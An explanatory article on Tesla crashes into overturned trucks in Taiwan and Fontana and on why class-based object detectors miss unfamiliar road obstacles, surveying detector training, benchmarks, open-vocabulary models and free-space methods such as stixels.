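# Crashes into Obstacles That Driving Systems Were Not Trained to Recognize

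## The Taiwan and Fontana crashes, and how a car perceives the road

Many new cars can steer, accelerate and brake by themselves on a highway while the driver watches, and many can also brake automatically when a collision looks imminent. Both features rely on software that uses sensor readings to determine what is ahead. The software handles cars, trucks, cyclists and pedestrians well, but it has been less reliable with rare obstacles like an overturned truck or a loose mattress. Cars under its control have hit such objects at speeds and in conditions where an attentive driver would have slowed down.

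One explanation is that the software was built to detect only a fixed list of object types, and an overturned truck matched none of them. Engineers have since built two kinds of neural network that don't rely on such a list. Free-space networks mark the road that is clear, and occupancy networks mark the space that something fills. These solve the problem only if the network detects an unfamiliar object early enough and the car then acts on it.

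### Taiwan, June 1, 2020

At 6:35 on a Monday morning, a delivery truck rolled onto its side at the 268.3-kilometer mark of Taiwan's National Freeway 1. Its driver, a 34-year-old surnamed Yeh, told police that he had been following a car too closely and swerved when it slowed. Nine minutes later, a white Tesla Model 3 in the inside lane hit the roof of the truck's cargo box. The times come from Taiwan News' *Video shows Tesla on autopilot slam into truck on Taiwan highway* (2020), the fullest English-language account.

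Traffic cameras filmed the approach. According to Stumpf (2020), in *Autopilot Blamed for Tesla's Crash Into Overturned Truck*, the truck lay across the two leftmost lanes, and Yeh stood in the road about 100 feet (30 meters) in front of it, trying to warn the oncoming car. He had to jump aside. Smoke came off the Tesla's tires about two seconds before impact, but the car still hit the truck hard enough to shove it several feet. The day was clear and sunny (Autoblog, *Watch a Model 3 drive straight into a flipped semi*, 2020), and another vehicle slowed and drove around the wreck (Fox News, *Tesla smashes into overturned truck while on Autopilot, report says*, 2020). Neither driver was seriously injured.

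The Tesla's driver, a 53-year-old surnamed Huang, told police that he had set Autopilot to 110 kilometers per hour (68 mph). Autopilot is Tesla's driver-assistance system, which keeps the car in its lane and at a safe distance from the vehicle in front. Huang said he had expected it to detect any obstacle and slow down or stop. When he realized that it would not, he braked, but it was too late.

The footage shows the truck's position, the daylight, the straight approach and the late braking, but only Huang's word supports the claim that Autopilot was on. Some reports made this claim sound more certain than it was. International Business Times, for example, presented it as a preliminary finding of the highway police. Autoblog, working from a translated news-agency report in which Huang spoke only of a "vehicle assist system", noted that he might have been using adaptive cruise control, which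 maintains speed and following distance but does not steer. A driver who has just hit a truck has some reason to blame the car, but nothing in the footage contradicts Huang.

It is also uncertain whether Huang or the car braked. The tire smoke is evidence of hard braking, but either could have caused it. Huang said he braked. Another Tesla owner, quoted by Taiwan News, guessed from the video that the car's automatic braking had engaged at the last moment. If so, some system in the car had detected the truck, but far too late.

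Gizmodo Australia's *Tesla Model 3 drives straight into overturned truck* (2020) concluded from the video that Autopilot had apparently failed to detect the large object in front of it. That is a reasonable guess, but a car that never detects a truck looks the same from the outside as one that detects it and then discards the detection. Only the car's internal logs could show which happened. When Taiwan News reported the crash, police were still investigating the cause and Tesla had not commented. Neither appears to have published an explanation since. The AI Incident Database, a public catalog of harms involving AI systems, lists the crash as incident 218, based on press reports.

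### Fontana, May 5, 2021

Eleven months later, a similar collision killed Steven Hendrickson, 35. At around 2:30 a.m., his Model 3 struck an overturned Mack truck on Interstate 210 in Fontana, California, 50 miles east of Los Angeles. The truck had overturned five minutes earlier, the California Highway Patrol said in ABC7's *Fatal Tesla crash on 210 Freeway near Fontana prompts investigation* (2021), and it blocked two lanes, according to a Reuters report in The Fiji Times. The Tesla also hit the truck's driver and a passing motorist who had stopped to help. Hendrickson died at the scene, and the other two went to the hospital with major injuries.

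On May 13 the Highway Patrol announced a preliminary determination that Autopilot "was engaged" before the crash. InsideEVs' *CHP Said Autopilot Was Engaged In Fatal Tesla Crash, Denied It Later* recounted that the agency withdrew this on May 14, saying it had made no final determination of what mode the car was in or whether the mode had contributed to the crash. The Los Angeles Times' *Tesla driver in fatal California crash had posted videos of himself* described videos Hendrickson had posted of himself riding with his hands off the wheel. The videos are evidence of a habit but cannot establish what he was doing that morning.

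The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, opened a special crash investigation of the Fontana crash. These investigations each study a single crash in depth. According to a Reuters report in Claims Journal, that June NHTSA listed 30 of them into Tesla crashes with suspected use of driver assistance. The crashes involved ten deaths, and NHTSA had ruled out Autopilot in three of the crashes. NHTSA sometimes publishes the results. Its *Special crash investigations* (2018) covers an earlier Tesla crash, but no such report on Fontana seems to have appeared.

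When federal investigators at NHTSA closed a long inquiry into Autopilot, they released *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), which gives aggregate figures for 956 crashes in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was in use. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle, object or person in its path, and 13 of those crashes were fatal. The Fontana crash falls within the period of the review, but the document does not name it.

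The most specific evidence comes from a 2024 Wall Street Journal video, transcribed by VoiceTube, a language-learning site. The Journal obtained video and partial data from Hendrickson's car and reported that Autopilot was on. Tesla told the newspaper that the car had warned Hendrickson 19 times to keep his hands on the wheel and had begun to brake before impact. Tesla said this in its own defense and has not released the full data, which Hendrickson's widow, whose suit against the company had a trial date in 2025, had been requesting for over a year. Autopilot issues hands-on-wheel warnings while it is steering, so Tesla's account is consistent with Autopilot running. If the car did begin to brake, some part of it had registered an obstacle, which would mean that the car at Fontana detected the truck too late rather than not at all.

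### How often drivers hit things in the road

Human drivers also hit things lying in the road. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *The Safety Impact of Road Debris* (2025) estimates that debris played a part in about 53,000 police-reported US crashes a year from 2018 through 2023, with 5,467 injuries and 72 deaths a year (95% confidence interval 55 to 89 deaths). Roughly 40,000 people die on US roads each year, so debris crashes account for a small share of the deaths.

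National crash databases do not record whether debris was involved. The researchers therefore read 901 of the 24,375 Michigan police reports that might have involved debris, worked out what share did involve it, and applied those shares to national counts. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's previous study, *The Prevalence of Motor Vehicle Crashes Involving Road Debris, United States, 2011-2014* (2016), estimated a similar number of crashes but 125 deaths a year. That study had too few severe crashes to treat them separately, and the foundation warns against comparing the two estimates, so the drop to 72 deaths is not evidence that roads became safer.

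In the new study, crashes in which a driver avoided the object and then hit something else accounted for about 11% of crashes but 49% of deaths, so swerving is often the more dangerous response for both people and software. The objects were so varied that it would be hard to write a complete list of things for a driving system to detect. Vehicle parts, mostly tires, accounted for 29% of the crashes. The rest included sofas, kayaks, barbecue grills, ladders, pallets, tree branches and dead animals, and in about a fifth of cases the police could not identify the object.

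The study counts loose objects, not wrecked vehicles, and excludes debris from a crash that had only just happened, so it would almost certainly not count either overturned truck. Its figures also don't separate cars with driver assistance from other cars. A reliable rate for Autopilot is hard to get because Tesla largely receives data only from crashes severe enough to trigger an airbag or a similar device, and NHTSA found that airbags deploy in only 18% of police-reported crashes.

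### From sensors to brakes

To brake for an obstacle, a car has to complete several steps, many times a second. Sensors take readings of the surroundings. Perception software uses the readings to identify things such as trucks and lane lines. Tracking software links each description to earlier ones, so that separate sightings become one object with a position and a speed. The planner uses the tracked objects to choose a path and a speed for the next few seconds, and a controller converts that choice into commands to the steering, motor and brakes.

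A fault at any step can end in the same crash. The perception system may miss the truck, or detect it so faintly and intermittently that the tracker drops it as noise. Or the tracker may report the truck correctly, but the planner may treat it as a false alarm or as something beside the lane. Designers need some filtering because a car that braked hard on the highway for every doubtful reading would soon cause a rear-end collision.

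A camera records the brightness and color of light at each pixel. Its images show fine detail, including signs and brake lights, but it does not measure distance. Software has to estimate distance from the apparent size of objects, how they shift as the car moves, or the difference between two cameras' views. In practice, a neural network learns to do this from examples, and it has fewer examples of unfamiliar objects.

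Radar sends out radio waves and picks up the echoes. The delay of an echo gives the distance to an object, and the change in its frequency, the Doppler shift, gives the speed at which the object is approaching. Radar works in the dark and in fog, but the units common on cars of that period measured direction, and especially height, poorly. A stopped truck, a bridge over the road and a metal plate in the asphalt all approach a moving car at the car's own speed, and these units could not reliably show which of them stood in the lane. Engineers therefore commonly gave little weight to echoes from stationary objects unless another sensor confirmed them.

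Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their return. A pulse that hits something 30 meters away comes back after 200 billionths of a second. Hundreds of thousands of measurements each second build a three-dimensional cloud of points, where a large object shows up as a solid shape whether or not software can classify it. Lidar costs more, works less well in heavy rain and fog, and produces points that are farther apart at greater distances. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, has dismissed it as expensive and unnecessary. The Los Angeles Times reported that Tesla's system used cameras, radar and short-range sonar at the time of the Fontana crash.

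### Driver assistance, emergency braking and driverless cars

Systems that use this same chain differ widely in what they require of the person in the front seat. SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts them into levels from 0 to 5. Autopilot is Level 2. NHTSA's *Summary Report* (2022) defines Level 2 systems as those that control both speed and steering while switched on but require the human driver to remain fully engaged in driving at all times. At Level 3, the car drives itself in limited conditions, and the person must take over when it asks. At Level 4, no one needs to take over as long as the car stays within the area and conditions it was designed for. A robotaxi with an empty driver's seat is a familiar example. A Level 5 car would be able to do this anywhere.

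Automatic emergency braking (AEB) is separate from these levels of automation. It can act whether a person or a Level 2 system is driving, but it brakes only when a crash looks imminent. A common test estimates the time to impact by dividing the distance to an obstacle by the speed at which the car is approaching it. At 110 km/h, or about 31 meters per second, a stationary truck 46 meters ahead is 1.5 seconds away. Makers set the time threshold low to avoid needless stops, so at highway speed AEB may brake too late to prevent a collision and only reduce its severity.

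In *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022), NHTSA examined 16 crashes in which Teslas with Autopilot on had struck emergency or road-maintenance vehicles. Collision warnings sounded in most of them immediately before impact, and AEB intervened in about half, but these backup functions reacted too late to be of much use. Autopilot itself gave up control, on average, less than one second before the first impact.

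The driver of a Level 2 car is supposed to catch the system's mistakes, which is one reason people disagree about what caused the crashes in Taiwan and Fontana. Missing an object is more dangerous in a driverless car because it has no driver to step in.

### The rival explanations

Within hours of the Taiwan crash, people had proposed several theories. One was that the sensors could not recognize the truck because of its odd shape. A car expert in the China Times said that Tesla's automatic braking worked only for moving vehicles, and that the car would warn of a stationary object but not stop for it. Other Tesla owners blamed the truck's white paint or the glare of the sun. Many people blamed Huang. The Truth About Cars' *Tesla Slams Into Overturned Truck in Probable Autopilot Failure* (2020) observed that the Model 3 had had ample time to stop.

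The last of these, driver inattention, explains why nobody intervened but not why the driver needed to. The evidence that inattention kept drivers from intervening is strong. In its 2024 review, NHTSA was able to measure how long the hazard would have been visible to an engaged driver in 109 frontal crashes. It was at least five seconds in 59 of them, including 19 in which it was at least ten. Among 135 incidents with usable data on the driver's response, 82% of drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all. NHTSA also faulted Autopilot, finding that its controls did too little to keep drivers engaged and that drivers had crashed while meeting the system's own requirements for attention. Huang's belief that the car would stop by itself fits this pattern well.

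The clearest statement of the theory that the car failed to recognize an odd shape came after the Fontana crash, from an expert who had reviewed the Journal's material. The expert said such systems tend to fail on things like an overturned double trailer because they were "not trained on the pictures" of one, and added that the wreck had lights, but in unusual positions. This explanation is plausible and comes from people who looked at real data, but the data were partial. The Journal noted that the information Tesla gives to drivers does not include the exact decisions Autopilot made. The expert was describing how these systems usually fail, rather than reading the cause of this crash from a log.

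Other crashes suggest that an obstacle does not need a strange shape for a car to hit it. In January 2018, a Tesla Model S was following another vehicle on a freeway in Culver City, California, when that vehicle changed lanes to go around a parked fire truck. The Tesla stayed in the lane, accelerated and hit the fire truck at about 31 mph, according to the NTSB, the federal board that investigates transport accidents. The fire truck was upright and had its emergency lights on. The 16 crashes in NHTSA's 2022 review also involved vehicles of ordinary shape. In April 2025, a car with driver assistance on ran into the back of a crash-attenuator truck, a vehicle built to shield road crews, according to a Freeway Bureau notice carried by the National Immigration Agency. This happened on the same Taiwanese freeway as the 2020 crash, about 14 kilometers away. All of the vehicles hit in these crashes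 were recognizable and nearly all were stationary, so the crashes fit the stationary-object theory better than the odd-shape theory.

The car's reported response to the man in the road in Taiwan is hard to explain with a simple version of either theory. Any detector is trained to recognize pedestrians, yet Taiwan News described the car heading straight for the man, Yeh, without slowing. This is weak evidence, since accounts differ on where he stood (Autoblog put him at the side of the road) and he did get out of the way. But if he was in the car's path, the truck's unfamiliarity cannot fully explain the car's behavior.

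The Journal's reporting raises another possibility, that a car's cameras can disagree about an obstacle. The newspaper obtained raw data from a different 2021 crash, near Los Angeles, in which a Tesla hit a wrecked pickup truck. One of the car's cameras detected the truck and another did not, and the car never slowed. John Bernal, a former Tesla employee who had labeled training images, told the newspaper that he had often noticed the cameras disagreeing about where an object was, which he attributed to poor calibration. Tesla dismissed Bernal in 2022 after he posted videos of Autopilot failures, so he is not a neutral witness, but the crash data are independent of his account.

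These theories are compatible. In a car that combined cameras with radar, the truck in Taiwan would normally have returned a strong radar echo. Software that discounted echoes from stationary objects would have ignored it unless the cameras also detected something. If the network processing the camera images had been trained on cars, upright trucks and pedestrians, but on nothing that looked like the roof of a box truck standing on edge, it would not have detected the truck. On this account, the system missed the truck because it was both stationary and unfamiliar, so neither sensor could make up for the other. Nobody outside Tesla can confirm this. The radar part of the account depends on how the software filters echoes, and the camera part on how a network trained on a fixed list of classes handles an object that belongs to none of them.

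## Why a detector with a fixed list of classes misses other objects

A class-based detector is a neural network that finds objects and assigns each one to a class from a fixed list, such as car, truck or pedestrian. These lists are short. For example, nuScenes, a widely used public dataset of driving scenes, scores detectors on ten classes. *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (Deniz and Koçyiğit, 2026) points out that police vehicles are not among the ten, so a detector loses points for drawing a correct box around a police car.

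If the camera network in the Taiwan crash used a fixed list of classes, its response to the roof of a box truck would have depended on how such a detector turns an image into bounding boxes and what it learned in training about everything not on the list.

### From an image to a short list of boxes

Faster R-CNN, a 2015 design that many later detectors copy, works in two stages. In the first, a small network scans the image and proposes boxes, often about a thousand, each with a score for how likely it is to contain an object. This stage is class-agnostic, meaning it can detect an object without classifying it.

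In the second stage, the detector examines the part of the image inside each candidate box, corrects the box's edges and computes a raw score for every class on the list. The list has one extra entry, background, for candidates that hold only road, sky or wall. A formula called softmax turns the raw scores z into probabilities p:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The probabilities for the listed classes and background add up to 1, so a higher probability for background leaves less for the classes. There is no option for "some other object". *Learning to Discover and Detect Objects* (2022) describes a network in which the part that corrects the edges of the boxes works for any object, but the original classifier covers only the classes that were labeled in training.

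The detector then deletes every box whose best class score is below a confidence threshold. Several of the remaining boxes usually land on the same object, so the detector keeps the highest-scoring one and deletes others that overlap it heavily. The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Two boxes of 100 square pixels each that share 60 have an IoU of 60/140, or 0.43.

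One-stage detectors such as RetinaNet skip the proposals and predict classes and boxes at every position in the image. Many have no background class and treat a region as background when all its class scores are low. They then filter the boxes in much the same way as two-stage detectors. In either design, the tracker normally receives only the remaining boxes and their class names, with no record of what the filters removed.

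### Training an unlabeled object as background

Annotators prepare training images by drawing a box around every object of a listed class and leaving everything else unmarked. The training software compares each candidate box with the drawn ones. If a candidate overlaps a drawn box enough (commonly an intersection over union, or IoU, of at least 0.5), it becomes an example of that box's class. Otherwise it usually becomes an example of background. A sofa left at the curb has no drawn box if sofas aren't a listed class, so it counts as background, just as the curb does.

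The standard training objective penalizes the network by −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the assigned answer. Each training step lowers the raw score of every other answer in proportion to that answer's probability, and raises the score of the assigned answer in proportion to 1 − p. Suppose the sofa's assigned answer is background, and the network gives it a 30% probability of being a car and 50% of being background. The step then pushes the "car" score down with a strength of 0.3 and the "background" score up with a strength of 0.5. The more an unlabeled thing resembles an object, the harder training pushes it toward background. The proposal stage similarly learns to give unlabeled objects low scores.

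Researchers have known for years that training wrongly treats unlabeled objects as background. *Improved Region Proposal Network for Enhanced Few-Shot Object Detection* (2023) gives the example of an unlabeled cow in a training photo. *Improving Open-World Object Localization by Discovering Background* (2025) attributes detectors' suppression of new objects in use to the same assumption. Some methods partly fix the problem. The method in *Label, Verify, Correct* (2021) marks doubtful regions as "ignore regions", which count neither as objects nor as background. The one in *Detecting the unknown in Object Detection* (2022) trains the classifier to classify unlabeled regions as unknown objects if the proposal stage scores them highly.

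*Object Detection as a Positive-Unlabeled Problem* (2020) measured this suppression during training. The researchers removed 10% of the labels at random, across all classes, and compared how often the network detected those objects just before and just after it trained on the images containing them. Detection dipped right after each such image, then recovered because the network kept seeing other, labeled examples of the same classes, which don't exist for a class with no labels.

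This account fits sofas and strollers, which appear unlabeled in ordinary street images, better than it fits overturned trucks. Hardly any training images contain an overturned truck, so the network has had little chance to learn to suppress one. More likely, the detector misses an overturned box truck because its roof, now vertical, looks like a pale flat wall. Training images contain many walls, all treated as background, and few or no labeled trucks that look like that.

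### The roof of a truck in numbers

Suppose a candidate box surrounds the roof of an overturned truck, and the detector's list has five classes. The raw scores below are invented, but a real detector does the same arithmetic.

| Entry | Raw score z | exp(z) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck | 1.2 | 3.32 | 12% |
| Bus | 0.9 | 2.46 | 9% |
| Car | 0.4 | 1.49 | 5% |
| Pedestrian | −1.5 | 0.22 | 1% |
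| Cyclist | −1.8 | 0.17 | 1% |
| Background | 3.0 | 20.09 | 72% |

A detector might give an upright truck seen from behind a raw score of 6.0 for truck, 2.0 for bus and 1.0 each for car and background, which makes "truck" 97% likely. With a threshold of 50%, the detector keeps the box around this truck, but it deletes any box in which no object class reaches 50% and reports clear road there.

The detector can miss the roof even when it assigns most of the probability to objects on its list. Suppose it gives truck 40%, bus 35%, the other classes 5% in total and background 20%. The probability that the box contains a listed object is then 80%, but the detector reports nothing because no single class reaches 50%.

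A threshold of 10% would have kept the box shown in the table, but a threshold that low also lets through many false boxes. In *On the Potential of Open-Vocabulary Models for Object Detection*, Ilyas, Freeman and Rottmann (2024) ran YOLOv8, a fixed-list detector, at this threshold on 447 road images containing stuffed toys, bottles, tree stumps and other obstacles. It drew boxes around 412 of the 557 obstacles, which is a good result for objects mostly off its list. It also drew 3,994 false boxes, about nine per image, which is too many for any planner to brake for.

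### Three kinds of miss

Some objects, such as a mattress on the highway, belong to no class on the list. The network was not trained to raise any score when a mattress appears, so at best it weakly matches the mattress to one of the listed classes.

Some missed objects belong to a listed class but appear in an unfamiliar pose. Every driving detector has "truck" on its list, but nearly all the labeled trucks are upright. Adding a class would help only if it were something like "overturned truck", with its own training images.

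In the remaining cases, the network gives a high score to the wrong class. Deniz and Koçyiğit found that a current segmentation model, SAM 3, outlined but mislabeled 19.2% of construction vehicles in nuScenes, typically as "truck". This error is nearly harmless for emergency braking, since a car should stop for either. It matters more when later software uses the label to decide how large an object is, whether it will move or whether it can be ignored. For example, a raised excavator arm may stick out of a truck-sized box.

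A detector can fail in more than one of these ways on the same object as the car approaches. It might classify an overturned truck as background at 150 meters and as a bus at 40 meters.

### Familiar objects in strange poses

In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) tested how well an image classifier, Inception-v3, recognized objects in unfamiliar poses. They rendered realistic 3D models of 30 traffic-related objects, 20 of them vehicles, against a plain background. The classifier named 83% of the renders correctly in ordinary views. When they rotated and moved the objects at random, it was right 3.09% of the time for the median object. A rotation of about 8 to 10 degrees could change a right answer to a wrong one.

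The 3% figure overstates the problem for driving. Many of the random positions were far from the camera, where the object looked small, and correct answers were concentrated at close range. The classifier also had to choose among 1,000 classes, far more than a driving system needs. But YOLOv3, an object detector trained on different images, also misidentified the object in 75.5% of the poses that Inception-v3 got wrong.

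The classifier's wrong answers had a median confidence of 0.21, compared with 0.41 for its right answers. A confidence threshold would discard many of the wrong answers, so the object would go unreported. But some wrong answers had high confidence, such as the label "fireboat" at 98% for one view of a fire truck. For the median object among the 30 tested, the classifier gave 240 different wrong labels with at least 70% confidence.

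A later study, *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, 2024), used a fairer test and also tested people. The test used 147 images of 51 kinds of object and offered two names for each image, so guessing would score 50%. Five leading vision networks averaged 99.6% on upright objects and 67.1% on rotated ones. Even one trained on 3.6 billion images scored only 70.1% on the rotated objects. People with unlimited time scored 98.9% on them.

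The researchers had chosen almost half of the rotated images because another network, EfficientNet, got them wrong. The five networks averaged 80% on the rest, so selection explains only part of the gap. People also lost their advantage when they saw a rotated object for only 40 milliseconds, scoring 69.8%, no better than the networks. With no time limit, they took two seconds on average, and a driver approaching an overturned truck in daylight usually has that long.

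Vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, varied widely in the same test. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 97.7% on rotated objects, GPT-4o 84.8% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 62.5%. Newer models have since replaced all three. Gemini's result shows that a machine can recognize objects in strange poses about as well as people do. Nobody has established which part of its design or training explains its higher score. A model of that size is also far slower than a detector built to run many times a second.

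The image networks that newer detectors build on still differ in how well they handle changes in viewpoint. *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025) compares how well such networks segment household objects from viewpoints they have no reference for. DINOv3 and CLIP degraded least. SigLIP2 and TIPS degraded substantially at extreme angles, and their performance on microwave ovens dropped sharply beyond 45 degrees. Choosing a better base network therefore helps, though results on household objects are only a rough guide to performance on trucks.

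### Objects that are not on the list

*CODA* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) collects 1,500 real driving scenes to measure the other main kind of miss. The scenes contain 5,937 unusual objects in 34 classes, including dogs, strollers, barriers and traffic cones. Each object blocked or was about to block the car's path, and was either outside the common classes or an unusual example of one. More than 90% were outside the common classes.

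The researchers tested detectors trained on three large driving datasets and measured their average recall, which is the share of objects found, averaged over overlap requirements from loose to very strict. An object counted as found even if the detector mislabeled it, for example by calling a dog a "pedestrian". The best detector, a RetinaNet, scored 12.8%, compared with 40.4% on images from the dataset it was trained on. Even at the loosest overlap requirement, an IoU of 0.5, it found 23.2% of the objects.

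Some of the drop has other causes. CODA's scenes come from Germany, Singapore and China, and the detectors also did worse there on common classes, by more than 21 percentage points on average. Traffic cones and barriers make up most of the unusual objects, so the score depends more on how well the detectors find these than on how well they find rarer objects such as sofas.

In CODA's tests, the class-agnostic proposal stage of Faster R-CNN scored 10.6% by itself, and the full detector scored 10.7% with the same training data. Removing the class names did not help, as one would expect if the proposal stage had also learned to treat unlabeled objects as background. The researchers did better with a tool that used geometry to find unusual objects. It grouped nearby lidar points into clusters, then used camera images to discard scenery and common road users. On the scenes from Germany, at an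 IoU of 0.5, it found 44.9% of the large unusual objects, while Faster R-CNN found 8.3%.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models on Self-driving Corner Cases* (2024) introduced CODA-LM, one of CODA's two successors. It tests whether vision-language models can describe such scenes and suggest how to drive through them, so it measures understanding more than detection. CODA-LM contains 9,768 images, according to *RAC3* (2024).

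The closer successor is *OpenAD* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2024), with 2,000 scenes and 206 classes. On the scenes taken from nuScenes, six image detectors trained on the nuScenes class list had zero recall for classes outside it. This is partly a result of the test, which requires roughly the right name as well as the right place, and a fixed-list detector cannot produce a name outside its list. CODA's 12.8% is a fairer measure of whether such a detector detects that an object is there.

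### Making the list longer

The obvious fix is to add the missing classes. CODA offers some support for this. Detectors did best on its unusual objects when trained on BDD100K, which has the longest class list of the three training datasets. Tires and other vehicle parts make up much of the debris that cars hit, so a few new classes would cover a lot of it. Labeling has also become cheaper. Xia and colleagues had a multimodal language model, which accepts both images and text, search for unusual objects and name them. It named about 90% correctly, though such models had trouble with open manholes and fallen wires.

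However, the list can never be complete. Even the police at the scene of a debris crash cannot always identify the object. Each new class also needs examples, which are scarce. Li and colleagues started with one million Chinese driving scenes and ended up with 1,057 that contained a suitable unusual object, spread over 32 classes.

Adding a class also requires retraining the network and labeling the new class in old images. If a company adds "sofa" but leaves the sofas in its existing images unlabeled, the network will keep learning to treat sofas as background.

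A longer list also does not solve the problem of unusual poses. Alcorn and colleagues trained a network on the poses that had fooled it, but this did not help much with other objects of the same class. Their training set had only 30 objects, and a carmaker with millions of cars on the road could gather far more variety, so it is still unclear whether such training would work at scale. Adding common debris to the list is worthwhile, but some objects will always be missing from it.

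### Detectors that take their list as text

Open-vocabulary detectors don't need a fixed list of classes. They learn from large collections of images paired with text. *Spatial Reasoning in Foundation Models* (2025) reports that one of these detectors, Grounding DINO 1.5, was trained on over 20 million image-text pairs. One part of the network turns a region of the image into a list of numbers, and another part does the same for a phrase such as "tree branch". Training makes the two lists more similar when the phrase describes the region. In use, the detector draws boxes around the regions that best match the phrases it receives, called prompts. Users can change what it looks for by typing new prompts, without retraining it.

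Open-vocabulary detectors vary widely in how well they detect unusual road objects. In the obstacle test by Ilyas and colleagues, the original Grounding DINO, given the prompt "objects on road", boxed 432 of the 557 obstacles and drew 489 false boxes. YOLOv8 found nearly as many obstacles but drew eight times as many false boxes. The other three open-vocabulary detectors each found 278 obstacles at most.

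In *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?*, Mütze, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on 179 street images, each with one labeled object lying in the road. The table shows some of their results at a score threshold of 0.1.

| Detector | Prompt | Objects found (of 179) | False boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | none (fixed list) | 37 | 680 |
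| Grounding DINO | "object" | 154 | 1,888 |
| Grounding DINO | "something on the street" | 100 | 2,400 |
| YOLO-World | "object on the street" | 133 | 197 |
| YOLO-World | "obstacle on the street" | 9 | 1 |

Some of the boxes counted as false probably surround real objects, because the dataset does not label everything in view. More worryingly, replacing "object" with "obstacle" in the prompt cut YOLO-World's detections from 133 to 9, a drop no engineer could have predicted from the meaning of the words.

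Detection also depended on where the object was in the image. The researchers used an image generator to add a robot at random places on a road, and Grounding DINO repeatedly missed it in certain parts of the image. Those parts differed from scene to scene. Generated objects do not look entirely real, so the detector may not miss real objects in exactly the same way.

A precise prompt avoids some of this vagueness, but someone still has to think of the object beforehand, as with a fixed list of classes. The hand-written prompts for one detector in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) include one as specific as "a buckboard wagon traveling on a public road alongside vehicles".

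Results are much worse on OpenAD, which counts an object only if the detector also names it correctly. For classes outside the nuScenes list, six open-vocabulary and similar detectors had recall between 1.3% and 10.2%. On the familiar classes, their recall was at most 21.4%, compared with 45.4% for the best fixed-list detector. Xia and colleagues therefore ran one detector of each kind and merged the results, which gave a recall of 46.7% on familiar classes and 10.1% on the others. A carmaker could do the same, but would have to run two networks.

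Newer models do much better on common objects. Deniz and Koçyiğit gave SAM 3 thirteen prompts covering the ten nuScenes classes. Without any training on that dataset, it outlined 87.5% of the objects and gave 84.2% the right name. Those ten classes leave out debris, so the test did not measure how well SAM 3 recognizes objects such as a mattress.

An outline in an image also does not show how far away the object is. When the researchers estimated distance from the cameras alone, the system scored 0.183 on the standard nuScenes scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.298 when they used lidar. A conventional lidar detector trained on nuScenes labels scored 0.596. Detectors that work from single images are also less accurate in unfamiliar surroundings. *OV3D-Bench* (2026) compares seven 3D detectors, five of them open-vocabulary, and reports precision up to 5.5 times higher for a model trained on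 the same kind of scenes as the test.

Computing time is the remaining problem. SAM 3 runs a separate query for each prompt, so a longer list takes longer to process. Even after Deniz and Koçyiğit made their system about fifteen times faster, it took about an hour on one graphics processor to process 6,019 moments of driving, each with six camera images. That is about 0.6 seconds per moment, during which a car at 110 km/h travels about 18 meters. Smaller models such as YOLO-World run fast enough for real-time use, but their results varied most with the wording of the prompt.

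## Free space: finding clear road instead of named objects

Fixed-list and open-vocabulary detectors both look for objects, so someone has to anticipate each object in a class list, a prompt or a training set. A free-space system instead looks for free space, the part of the road surface that it judges clear to drive on. The planner should treat everything else as blocked, even if no detector has identified it.

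A class-based detector treats the road as clear unless it finds enough evidence of a known object, such as a truck, whereas a free-space system treats the road as blocked unless it finds enough evidence of clear asphalt. In the earlier example of an overturned truck's roof, the detector reported nothing because no single class reached 50%. If a free-space network gave the same patch of the image a 20% probability of being clear road, it would mark the patch as blocked, however the other 80% was divided among trucks, buses and walls.

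Detecting free space also changes the dangerous mistakes a system can make. A strange object should no longer be a problem, but the system may mistake an object that resembles asphalt for clear road, and strange-looking asphalt may make the car brake unnecessarily.

### Free space and drivable area

Levi, Garnett and Fetaya (2015) noted in *StixelNet* that "free-space detection" can mean either finding the nearest obstacles or marking out the road. The two tasks differ at the roadside, because a lawn is neither road nor obstacle. They can also differ within the lane, because many datasets label the drivable area (the surface on which traffic may drive), which can include road underneath an object.

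For example, the driving model in *PhysWAM* (2026) takes its drivable region from a map by joining the outlines of roads, intersections and parking lots. A mattress in the lane does not change the map, so the road beneath it stays labeled drivable. The labels in *AffordDrive3D* (2026) deliberately include the ground behind vehicles, so that they describe the road surface rather than whatever is temporarily on it. Both models learn about obstacles from separate labels, so this design is reasonable. But a network trained only on these drivable-area labels could mark the road under an overturned truck as drivable and still match its labels.

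The drivable areas labeled in *BDD100K* (2018) mostly stop at vehicles and other objects, but they also depend on lanes and right of way. One category covers the lane where the car has priority, and another covers lanes it could move into.

### Stixels

The first main method used geometry and needed no training. In 2009, Hernán Badino, Uwe Franke and David Pfeiffer proposed describing a street scene with stixels, narrow vertical strips that rise from the road wherever an obstacle begins. The carmaker Daimler developed the idea for years. *The Stixel World* (Cordts, Rehfeld and colleagues, 2017) presented stixels as a shared layer for detection, tracking and mapping software, between raw pixels and objects.

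Stixels usually require two cameras mounted side by side. A nearby object shifts more between the two images than a distant one. This shift, called disparity, gives the distance:

d = f · B / Z

Here d is the disparity in pixels, f the focal length in pixels, B the distance between the cameras and Z the distance to the object. In *Lost and Found*, Pinggera, Ramos and colleagues (2016) used cameras with a focal length of 2,300 pixels, set 21 centimeters apart. With these cameras, the disparity is about 24 pixels at 20 meters and 5 pixels at 100 meters.

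On a flat road, disparity shrinks by B/H per row of pixels from the bottom of the image upward, where H is the height of the cameras. On an upright surface it stays constant, because every point is about equally far away. The stixel algorithm first fits a model of the road surface. It then divides each image column into the road and upright strips that best match the measured disparities. The result is a list of strips with distances and heights, which is much the same for an upright bus and an overturned truck.

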